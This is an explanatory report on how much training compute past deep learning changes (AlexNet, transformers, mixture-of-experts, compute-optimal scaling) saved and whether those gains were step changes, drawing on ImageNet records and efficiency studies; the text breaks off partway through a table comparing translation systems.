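# How much efficiency past architectural changes in deep learning gained, and whether the gains were step changes

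## What a compute-equivalent gain measures

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numbers, called parameters, until the networks do well on examples. Since 2012, four changes in how researchers build and train these networks have had wide effects: the turn to deep learning itself in 2012, the move from recurrent networks to transformers after 2017, mixture-of-experts models, and compute-optimal scaling. Each let researchers reach a given level of performance with less computation. The usual measure of this saving is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which a new method cuts the training computation needed for a given level of performance. A gain of 4 means that the new method needs a quarter of the computation to reach the same performance.

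The size of these factors bears on whether AI methods improve smoothly through many small steps or through a few large ones with long periods of little progress in between, a question Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for the cost per token. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change,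 takes about four. So a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs roughly

C ≈ 6ND

operations. Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, comes out at 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by this rule. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³, which is close enough when the comparisons of interest are in factors of two or ten. The rule holds for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

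Performance also has to be measured, usually by cross-entropy loss for language models. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a large sample of text. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent.

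No model can bring the loss to zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss is a floor set by the randomness, or entropy, of the data. The reducible loss is the rest, and better models or more training can lower only this part. Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they infer it by fitting curves. In the fits for web text that Gundlach and colleagues collected, it ranges from 1.68 to 2.01.

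A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, its data or its training compute. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

where E is the irreducible loss, A is a constant, and γ is the scaling exponent, the number that determines how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible loss becomes a straight line with slope −γ. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curve without a floor, found an exponent of about 0.05 for transformer language models over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Henighan and colleagues later fitted the same kind of curve to models of images, video and mathematical problems.

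When the scaling exponent γ is small, a slight error in the measured loss, the irreducible loss or the exponent can cause a large error in the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose one model's reducible loss is 10 percent lower than another's. To match it, the worse model would need 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2, times as much compute if γ is 0.05, but only about 2.9 times as much if γ is 0.1.

### The four changes

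Before 2012, the leading systems for recognizing objects in photographs worked in two stages. Engineers designed formulas that turned an image into a list of descriptive numbers, called features, and only the second stage, a classifier, learned from labeled examples. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest, learned both stages together. It had 60 million parameters, ran on graphics processors and took raw pixel color values as input, according to the organizers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The runner-up combined linear classifiers with Fisher vectors, a hand-designed summary of the local patterns in an image. A year later, the vast majority of entrants used deep convolutional networks, the family AlexNet belongs to.

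The second change concerns sequences such as text. The standard tool had been the recurrent network, especially a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that because each state depends on the one before, the steps have to happen in order, and training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Information from an early token must also survive every step between it and the later token where it is needed. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, an architecture without recurrence. In an operation called attention, the transformer computes, for each position, a weight for every other position available to it and takes a weighted average of their contents.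 Attention handles all positions of a training text at once and connects any two of them in a single step, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a transformer in which part of a layer is replaced with many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus et al., 2021) used just one expert per token, although earlier researchers had conjectured that routing would not train properly with fewer than two. Adding experts adds parameters but leaves the work per token almost unchanged. N in the formula 6ND must therefore count only the parameters active on a token, which can be a small fraction of the total. A drawback of routing is that when too many tokens go to one expert, the surplus passes through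 the layer unprocessed.

Compute-optimal scaling leaves the network alone and changes how researchers spend the budget. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the same sum can pay for a large model and little text or for a smaller model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term is the irreducible loss, the second is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. With a fixed compute budget, shrinking the second term enlarges the third, and the best model minimizes their sum. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger, with about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal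 proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, was a quarter of the size, and did better on a large range of tasks.

### From one factor to a function of compute

The term compute-equivalent gain comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as connecting it to a calculator or prompting it to work step by step. The published improvements were on different tests and in different units, so they converted all of them into extra training compute. The procedure has four steps:

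1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need in order to reach p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

The models without the technique should be trained as efficiently as possible. If a large comparison model is badly trained, extra compute seems to improve results little, and the estimated gain comes out too high. Davidson and colleagues say this inflated their own estimate for step-by-step prompting. Published results often give only a bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools, outscored the far larger GPT-3 on certain tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, so the result shows only that the gain on those tests exceeded 20. A huge gain may only show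 that extra compute barely improves performance on the task. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of techniques on a mathematics test, and treated such figures as a sign that their assumed curve was wrong.

The same procedure works for a change in architecture or in training. The older method is then called the reference algorithm, and the result depends on which one is chosen. It may also depend on the scale of the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues deal with scale by replacing the single factor with a CEG function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f has the same value everywhere, the gain is scale-invariant. If it varies with C, the gain is scale-dependent. (Some researchers use other words for this: Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, speak of compute-independent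 and compute-dependent advances.)

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.04 and a new one an exponent of 0.05, and that they reach the same reducible loss at these amounts of compute:

| Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Reducible loss of both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 2.64 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.00 | 4 |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 1.66 | 10 |
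| 10²² | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.38 | 25 |

On a graph of reducible loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, each method is a straight line that falls as compute increases, and the new method's line is steeper. The gain is the horizontal distance between the lines. At a reducible loss of 2.00, the old method needs 4 times as much compute as the new one, and at 1.66 it needs 10 times as much. For any two such lines, the gain grows as C raised to the power 1 − γ(old)/γ(new), where C is the old method's compute. Here that power is 0.2, so every hundredfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 2.5. The lines meet near 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a researcher who tried the new method only at that scale would see no benefit, and below it the new method would do worse.

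If the two exponents had been equal, the lines would be parallel and the gain would be the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the difference between the two losses still shrinks toward zero in this case, so the advantage might seem to be fading when it is constant. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that parallel lines are the more common finding, but their own technique, which deepens a network during training, is an exception. Its gain is 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and they project that it will reach 2.7 at 10²⁵.

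When a gain depends on scale, the definitions of Davidson and colleagues and of Gundlach and colleagues give different numbers. In the example, if 10¹⁸ FLOP is the old method's budget, the new method needs a quarter of that to match it, and the gain is 4. If 10¹⁸ FLOP is the new method's budget, the old method needs 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match it, and the gain is 5.6. Both figures are correct, but they compare the same two lines at different heights. A quoted gain is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale and which method that scale refers to.

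Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. In the example, training with the new method on 10¹⁹ FLOP amounts to 10²⁰ FLOP of effective compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that if each year's innovations halve the compute required for a fixed performance, effective compute doubles every twelve months. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the name is somewhat misleading because many of the measurements also pick up improvements in training data. If gains depend on scale, the trend also partly reflects growth in the amount of compute used for training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past improvement in algorithms would have looked slower if nobody had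 built the data centers.

### Years of progress, step changes and increments

Whether a gain of 10 is large depends on how fast the field was already moving. The conversion is

years of progress = log(gain) / log(annual rate)

where the annual rate is the factor by which effective compute had been growing each year, at constant physical compute, before the change. Take a rate of 3, which is close to the estimate for language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who have the required compute halving about every eight months. A gain of 10 is then worth log 10 / log 3, or 2.1 years. A gain of 4 is worth 1.3 years. In a slower field, with a rate of 1.3, the same gain of 10 would be worth 8.8 years.

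AI Impacts, a research group that has studied jumps in the history of technology, uses years in the same way. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as a jump above the earlier trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that passed since the last data point. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that is 100 years of progress in 5, and a discontinuity of 95 years. The group records jumps of more than ten years and calls those of 100 years or more large. It labels a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be surprising. By 2020 it had found ten events with robust discontinuities of more than 100 years and 53 with smaller or less robust ones, according to its *Discontinuous progress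 investigation* (2015). Those counts are weak evidence of how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain them.

By this standard, a step change is a gain that puts a field at least ten years ahead of where its earlier rate of progress would have taken it, and an increment is a gain that the earlier rate would have delivered in about the same time. A gain can fall between the two. For example, if the gain of 10 arrives one year after the previous best method in the field with a rate of 3, the discontinuity is 1.1 years, which is visible on a graph but far short of ten. A step change in that field would require a gain of about 59,000 even if no time had passed, while in the field with a rate of 1.3, a gain of 14 would be enough. The ten-year threshold is a convention, and the number of years is more informative than the label.

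Scale-dependent gains fit this scheme badly because they grow with compute, which makes the trend steeper without a jump on any particular date. A laboratory gets 1.3 years of progress if it adopts the invented method when the old method would have used 10¹⁸ FLOP. Once the comparison moves to 10²² FLOP, the same method is worth 2.9 years, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime.

### What the measure leaves out

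FLOP counts don't measure how long training takes. A transformer and an LSTM can take very different amounts of time to perform the same number of operations, because the LSTM has to process each text in order. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which organizes the attention calculation on a chip in a way that saves time and energy without lowering the count. A change that only lets a laboratory use more processors at once has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, even if it makes possible a training run that nobody could have finished before.

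A compute-equivalent gain also leaves out memory. An MoE model saves operations, but its idle experts still take up memory. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a related case, multi-query attention, which saves memory and brought minimal benefit in small models but became important in large ones. The measure also leaves out the compute needed to use a finished model. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needs less compute each time someone uses it, which was one of its attractions.

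Some changes mainly make training more reliable. Gundlach and colleagues found only modest gains from newer ways of normalizing the numbers inside a network and from different learning-rate schedules (which set how much the parameters are adjusted at each step), but they credit these changes with making training materially more stable. A comparison between two successful runs leaves out the benefit of avoiding failed runs.

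The length of the test passages also affects the result. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. An average over short passages will therefore understate the transformer's advantage on long documents.

The gain cannot be calculated for some abilities, because step 3 of the procedure requires an amount of compute at which the old method catches up, and there may be none. If the old method's performance levels off, f(C) is undefined for every level of performance beyond that plateau. Davidson and colleagues give the example of software agents that browse the web and execute code. A language model without those connections cannot do such tasks at any size, so the gain has no numerator. The 2012 change raises the same problem if the accuracy of hand-designed features stops rising as compute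 increases. A compute-equivalent gain would then exist only for the range of accuracy that both methods can reach.

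## ImageNet competition records and the 2012 change to deep learning

The main evidence on the size of the 2012 change is the results of the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010. Teams wrote programs to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2012 they had about 1.28 million labeled photographs for training and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organizers kept secret. Teams sent their predictions to a server for scoring. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the percentage of photographs for which all five were wrong.

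| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% |

The results up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* and the last two from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Before AlexNet, every entry had an error above 25 percent. The official ImageNet results for 2012 list five other teams in the classification task, all using hand-designed features. The best of them had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's team also submitted an entry with an error of 15.3 percent, which some accounts quote instead, but that entry also used training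 images from outside the contest.

The error rate fell proportionally less in 2012 than in 2014 or 2015. The 2012 fall stands out because the rate had fallen only 9 percent the year before. The record looks more like the start of much faster progress than a single leap.

Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, because the organizers replaced 321 of the categories in 2011 and another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the paper that introduced AlexNet, gives a cleaner comparison. On the 2010 test photographs, the contest winner had an error of 28.2 percent, the best method published between the contest and AlexNet had 25.7 percent, and AlexNet had 17.0 percent. The improvement is a little smaller on this fixed test than in the yearly results, but the change of categories can't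 account for it.

### The jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in 2020, converts the jump into years. Its data are the contest errors from 2010 to 2012, and the two results before AlexNet set the earlier rate. The answer depends on the scale. Going from 50 to 49 percent error is presumably easier than halving an error of 2 percent, so the researchers thought the logarithm or the inverse of the error more likely to follow a straight line than the error itself. The calculation from the winning scores runs as follows:

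| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Less the one year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts reports the jumps as 3, 4 and 6 years and concludes that AlexNet did not pass its ten-year threshold. The jumps also stay under ten years with some changes in the data. They are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years with the scores on the 2010 test photographs and one year between results, and 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years with the 15.3 percent entry. The same group found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it sampled, but not in image recognition, even though its sample favors trends with jumps.

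The conclusion is still fragile, because the earlier trend consists of two points, the fewest for which AI Impacts will calculate a jump. The study calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The estimated rate of earlier progress depends on a single result, that of the Xerox team, which won in 2011. If that team's error had been 27.0 percent instead of 25.8, the discontinuity would have been 7.8 years on the raw error, 10.5 on the logarithm and 14.2 on the inverse. Only four teams took part in 2011, and the second-best had an error of 31.0 percent. Without the Xerox team, the contest would have shown no progress between 2010 and 2011, and there would have been no rate for converting the jump into years.

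Another reasonable baseline is the best error from hand-designed features, which fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 26.2 percent in 2012, or one point a year. AlexNet was 9.8 points ahead of the runner-up. At the pace of those two years, that lead equals 9.8 years of progress measured by raw error, 12.7 by its logarithm and 16.9 by its inverse. Part of the difference between the two baselines' results may come from the dog breeds, which probably made the 2012 contest harder. The safest conclusion is that AlexNet was worth several years of earlier progress and possibly more than ten.

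PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that started in 2005, can't extend the ImageNet series backward because it had 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 images. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) covers a longer period by comparing programs with people. Five untrained volunteers labeled ImageNet photographs with a median accuracy of 81 percent. Programs took about 14 years to reach that level, counting from an early convolutional network of 1998 to AlexNet, and then three more years to pass the best trained human annotator, whose error was 5.1 percent. This is consistent with faster progress after 2012, although the gap between the two human levels may not be a fair measure of progress.

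### What AlexNet combined

Little in AlexNet's basic design was new. It is a convolutional network, a type from the 1980s that slides small learned filters across an image so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it with backpropagation, the standard method for the backward pass, which also dates from before 1990.

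They added two recent techniques, rectified linear units (ReLUs) and dropout. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The usual units of the time had an S-shaped response that flattened at both ends, which slowed learning. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step, so units can't depend on particular other units. This reduces overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

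AlexNet also depended on data and hardware. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), which were made for video games and can do many calculations at once. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet would have failed without ImageNet, released in 2009, and would have been impossible without CUDA, Nvidia's 2006 platform for using its GPUs for work other than graphics.

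Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effects of several parts of their design separately. In a small four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, ReLUs reached a training error of 25 percent in one-sixth of the steps that the older units needed. A step takes about the same compute with either type of unit, so this is a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 6. However, the result is for training error on a small task, and the reference algorithm is another neural network. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, using more compute to get more out of a limited set of images.

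The individual changes had small effects on the ImageNet top-5 error. Normalizing the units' outputs lowered it by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network summarizes neighboring outputs lowered it by 0.3. A network spread over two GPUs had an error 1.2 points lower than a smaller one on a single GPU. The winning entry also averaged the predictions of five networks. This lowered the error by 1.8 points from a single network's 18.2 percent, which accounts for 1.8 points of the 9.8-point lead over the runner-up, but it took five times the training compute.

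The layer sizes in the paper allow an estimate of that compute. One image requires about 0.72 billion multiplications, each with an addition, for the forward pass. With the backward pass included, training costs about 4.3 billion operations per image, six for each pair. The network went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, which makes 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ for all five networks. (The rule 6ND would give only 3.9 × 10¹⁶ for one network, because a convolutional network uses the same filter parameters at many positions in each image.)

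Krizhevsky and colleagues' own account suggests that the jump depended on compute and data as well as architecture. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, they say that the deep networks of the 1980s had disappointed because those networks needed far more labeled data and vastly more computation. They call the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Their account carries some weight because they could have claimed more of the credit for their own design.

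But AlexNet's rivals in 2012 had the same training images, so data can't explain why it beat them. A slightly deeper AlexNet also led on a dataset of a different size, an older version of ImageNet with 8.9 million images and 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error was 40.9 percent, against 60.9 percent for the best published result. That is a third lower, about the same reduction as on the 2010 test images.

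Compute is harder to rule out, because the contest didn't limit or record it. GPUs were available to everyone, and at least one rival had used them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* describes a 2011 entry from the University of Amsterdam that trained a classifier for hand-designed features on a GPU. It won that year's object-locating task with an error of 42.5 percent, which AlexNet's team cut to 34.2 percent a year later. A GPU was evidently not enough without a method that could make good use of it. Most plausibly, the convolutional network could turn large amounts of data and compute into accuracy, and both had only just become available in sufficient quantity. If so, the jump can't be divided cleanly among the network, the data and the compute, since each would have helped little without the others.

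### Earlier networks trained on GPUs

At least one similar network had won a contest before AlexNet. Researchers in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had been training neural networks on GPUs for some years. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) dates their first record on MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition, to 2010, using a deep network without convolution. In 2011, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, reported the best published results on CIFAR-10 and on NORB, a set of pictures of toys.

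Schmidhuber (2021), in the retrospective *2011*, lists four contest wins that followed between May 2011 and September 2012: Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation, and cancer detection in medical images. In the traffic sign contest, the network had an error of 0.56 percent, against 1.16 percent for people, and the closest competing program was also a convolutional network. Schmidhuber is not a neutral source, as head of the laboratory and a critic of the credit AlexNet received. But the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* also credits the group with four wins, and adds that they were on smaller datasets and did not change the field.

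The improvements were about as large as AlexNet's. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, a report from February of that year, compared their networks with the best earlier results:

| Task | Best earlier error | Their error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% |
| Chinese characters, scanned | 10.0% | 6.5% | 35% |
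| Chinese characters, from pen movements | 7.6% | 5.6% | 26% |

The earlier methods for Chinese characters all relied on a separate feature-extraction step, while the networks worked from raw pixels. The training set of scanned characters had 939,000 images, not many fewer than ImageNet, but each was grayscale and only 48 pixels square. AlexNet took in about 65 times as many numbers per image.

Cireşan and colleagues used neither ReLUs nor dropout. Schmidhuber concludes that the two techniques helped but were not necessary for winning contests, and that faster training on GPUs was the important advance. But Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks with the older units. Both may be right, because a sixfold saving in training time matters much more when a run takes a week than when it takes a day.

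Cireşan and colleagues estimate that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that well-written GPU code added a further speedup of 50 to 100 times. Without the GPU code, they say, training on the Chinese characters would have taken more than a year. The new methods therefore reached different tasks at different times between 2010 and 2012, roughly in order of how much computation each task needed. ImageNet needed the most and came late. Its record shows a sudden jump partly because no network of this kind won in 2010 or 2011, when less accurate versions might have made the improvement look more gradual.

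### Why the gain in compute is unknown, and may be undefined

The 2012 change has no measured compute-equivalent gain. Calculating one would require knowing how much compute a system with hand-designed features needed to reach AlexNet's 16.4 percent error rate. The contest organizers recorded error rates but not compute, and no such system came close to AlexNet's error rate in the contests up to 2012.

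The 2012 ImageNet results include two entries from one team, Xerox and the French institute INRIA, that give some indication of how such systems improved with size. One system described each photograph with 64,000 numbers and had an error of 33.4 percent. The other used about a million numbers and had an error of 27.1 percent. If compute grows in proportion to the length of the description and the error keeps falling along the same power law, the description would have to grow about 700-fold more to reach AlexNet's error of 16.4 percent. If the power law levels off at a floor of 10 percent error, the factor is about 5,000. If the floor is 17 percent, no description would be long enough to match AlexNet, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined at that level of accuracy.

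These figures only illustrate the problem, because two entries are too few to show where the floor lies, and these two also combined their shape and color features in different ways. There is still good reason to expect a floor. If the hand-written feature formulas discard the details that distinguish two breeds of dog, extra compute for the classifier can't recover them.

Engineers could have written better formulas, as they had for years, but that would have changed the reference algorithm, and the improvement would have come from human work rather than compute. No one knows how far that work could have gone, because most of the field switched to neural networks within a year.

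Researchers could still measure the gain by comparing the compute each approach needs to reach the runner-up's 26.2 percent error rate. A small convolutional network might need little compute, or it might need more than the hand-designed system did. Krizhevsky and colleagues hold that hand-engineered methods do not scale as well as learned ones. If so, the gain depends on scale, and at the compute budgets of the 1990s it may have been less than 1, meaning that learned methods needed more compute for the same accuracy. Compute measurements of such gains begin only with AlexNet, whose accuracy later networks matched with 44 times less compute.

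## Matching old results with less compute in images and translation

The 44-fold figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). They took a score that an earlier model had reached, found the later model that matched it with the least training compute, and divided the old compute by the new. This method doesn't require estimating how the earlier model would have performed with more compute. The ratio is one value of the CEG function, f(C), where C is the compute of the original training run.

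### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

The target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent on ImageNet, which a public re-implementation of AlexNet reaches. This is about four points below the accuracy in the original AlexNet paper. Hernandez and Brown trained 14 later architectures on ImageNet and recorded how many epochs, or passes through the training images, each needed to reach the target. They got the figures for a fifteenth, EfficientNet, from its developers. For each architecture, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of epochs to get the total operations used in training.

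AlexNet, from 2012, was trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet, from 2019, matched its accuracy after four epochs and used half as many operations per image, so it took 44 times less compute. "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that the compute required to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

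Five models in turn set a new record for the least compute. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's summary of the study. The last two columns compare how long each improvement took with how long it would have taken at the series' average pace, a factor of about 1.7 a year.

| Model | Date | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Years since previous record | Years at average pace |
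|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

No single model stands out. GoogLeNet made the largest gain, but it arrived more than two years after AlexNet and was less than half a year ahead of the average pace. ShuffleNet was about a year ahead, but it followed a period of slow progress. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the average pace would have required a gain of more than 200-fold, about five times the gain of the whole series.

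The models saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed one-eleventh as many epochs. ShuffleNet needed about a quarter as many epochs as AlexNet and used 5.5 times fewer operations per image.

ResNet is missing from the table, although it won the 2015 contest with the largest proportional fall in error of any year. ResNet-50, a version with 50 layers, needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the target, but almost twice as much as GoogLeNet. It was too large for so modest a target, and when Hernandez and Brown scaled it down, its efficiency improved 2.1-fold, which put it slightly ahead of GoogLeNet. A comparison at an old level of accuracy can therefore miss much of the value of a design whose main advantage is that it can reach higher accuracy.

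Architecture is also only part of what changed between these models. Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to several ideas, including batch normalization, sparser connections, automated search for good designs, and residual connections, which let a signal skip over layers. Batch normalization keeps the values inside a network in a steady range by rescaling them across each batch of examples. Its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to match an earlier network, Inception, by a factor of 14. A gain that large would take almost five years at the average pace of the AlexNet series, which makes batch normalization the best candidate for a step change in this period.

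But no such step appears in the AlexNet series. Batch normalization came out in 2015, and the record improved only 2.6-fold between GoogLeNet, which lacked it, and MobileNet, which used it. The saving may depend on the network and the accuracy required. An attempt to isolate the saving failed because ShuffleNet did not learn at all without batch normalization.

### How firm the 44-fold figure is

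The figure depends on when the original training run stopped. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 epochs and used the remaining third of its compute to gain the last 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. Any matched comparison has this problem, because the old model's total includes any late training that barely improved its results, while the new model's compute is counted only until it reaches the target.

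The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. In the first trials, many of the newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Replacing the sudden cuts with a smooth decline often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. Because the newer networks got the smooth schedule while AlexNet kept its original one, part of the 44-fold gain may come from better training rather than better networks.

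Other choices probably made the estimate too low. The newer networks had little tuning to reach a low accuracy target quickly, and the re-implemented AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original. A range of perhaps 30 to 100 would cover these uncertainties reasonably well, though nobody has measured its upper end. Even a 100-fold gain over seven years is a factor of 1.9 a year, not very different from 1.7.

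### The transformer against older translation systems

The usual translation test is a set of news sentences from a 2014 workshop, with separate tasks for English to German and English to French. The score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences in the machine's translation also occur in a human one.

Hernandez and Brown compare the transformer with a sequence-to-sequence model of 2014, in which one LSTM reads the English sentence and another writes the French one. The older system scored 34.8 and took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers, called the base model, used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in all and passed 34.8 about a fifth of the way through:

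4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

The ratio of 61 is for equal performance. Over the full run the ratio would be only 12, but by then the transformer had a much better score of 38.1.

That figure is too high for the transformer alone because it covers three years of research. Between 2014 and 2017, translation systems added attention to their LSTMs, which let the network writing the translation look back at any word of the source sentence. The same study also compares the larger transformer with GNMT, a 2016 Google system that already used attention with LSTMs, and the gain there was 9-fold.

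*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson and colleagues, calculates a 20- to 50-fold compute saving differently. Their own small training runs tested later refinements, not the transformer itself, so the estimate depends entirely on the results that Vaswani and colleagues published when they introduced it. For the lower figure, they divide the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used by the best earlier system by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, which gives 23. (They describe this as a French result, but the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ figure is for the German task.) For the upper figure, they divide the 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP used by the best earlier French system by the big transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹, which gives 52.

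In both cases the older system is ConvS2S, which is a convolutional network. Neither ratio compares a transformer with an LSTM.

### Why the same results give gains from 1 to more than 300

In a 2021 LessWrong debate about whether AI advances gradually or in jumps, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a 10- to 100-fold efficiency gain from the transformer. Christiano, who argued for gradual progress, was surprised that the gain could be as large as 100-fold and counted it as evidence against his view. Yudkowsky suggested having someone check the claim.

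The table uses published scores and compute figures. The German gains are relative to the base transformer, which scored 27.3, and the French gains are relative to the big transformer, which scored 41.8. The MoE system is an LSTM network with mixture-of-experts layers.

| Older system | German score | German FLOP | Gain | French score | French FLOP | Gain |
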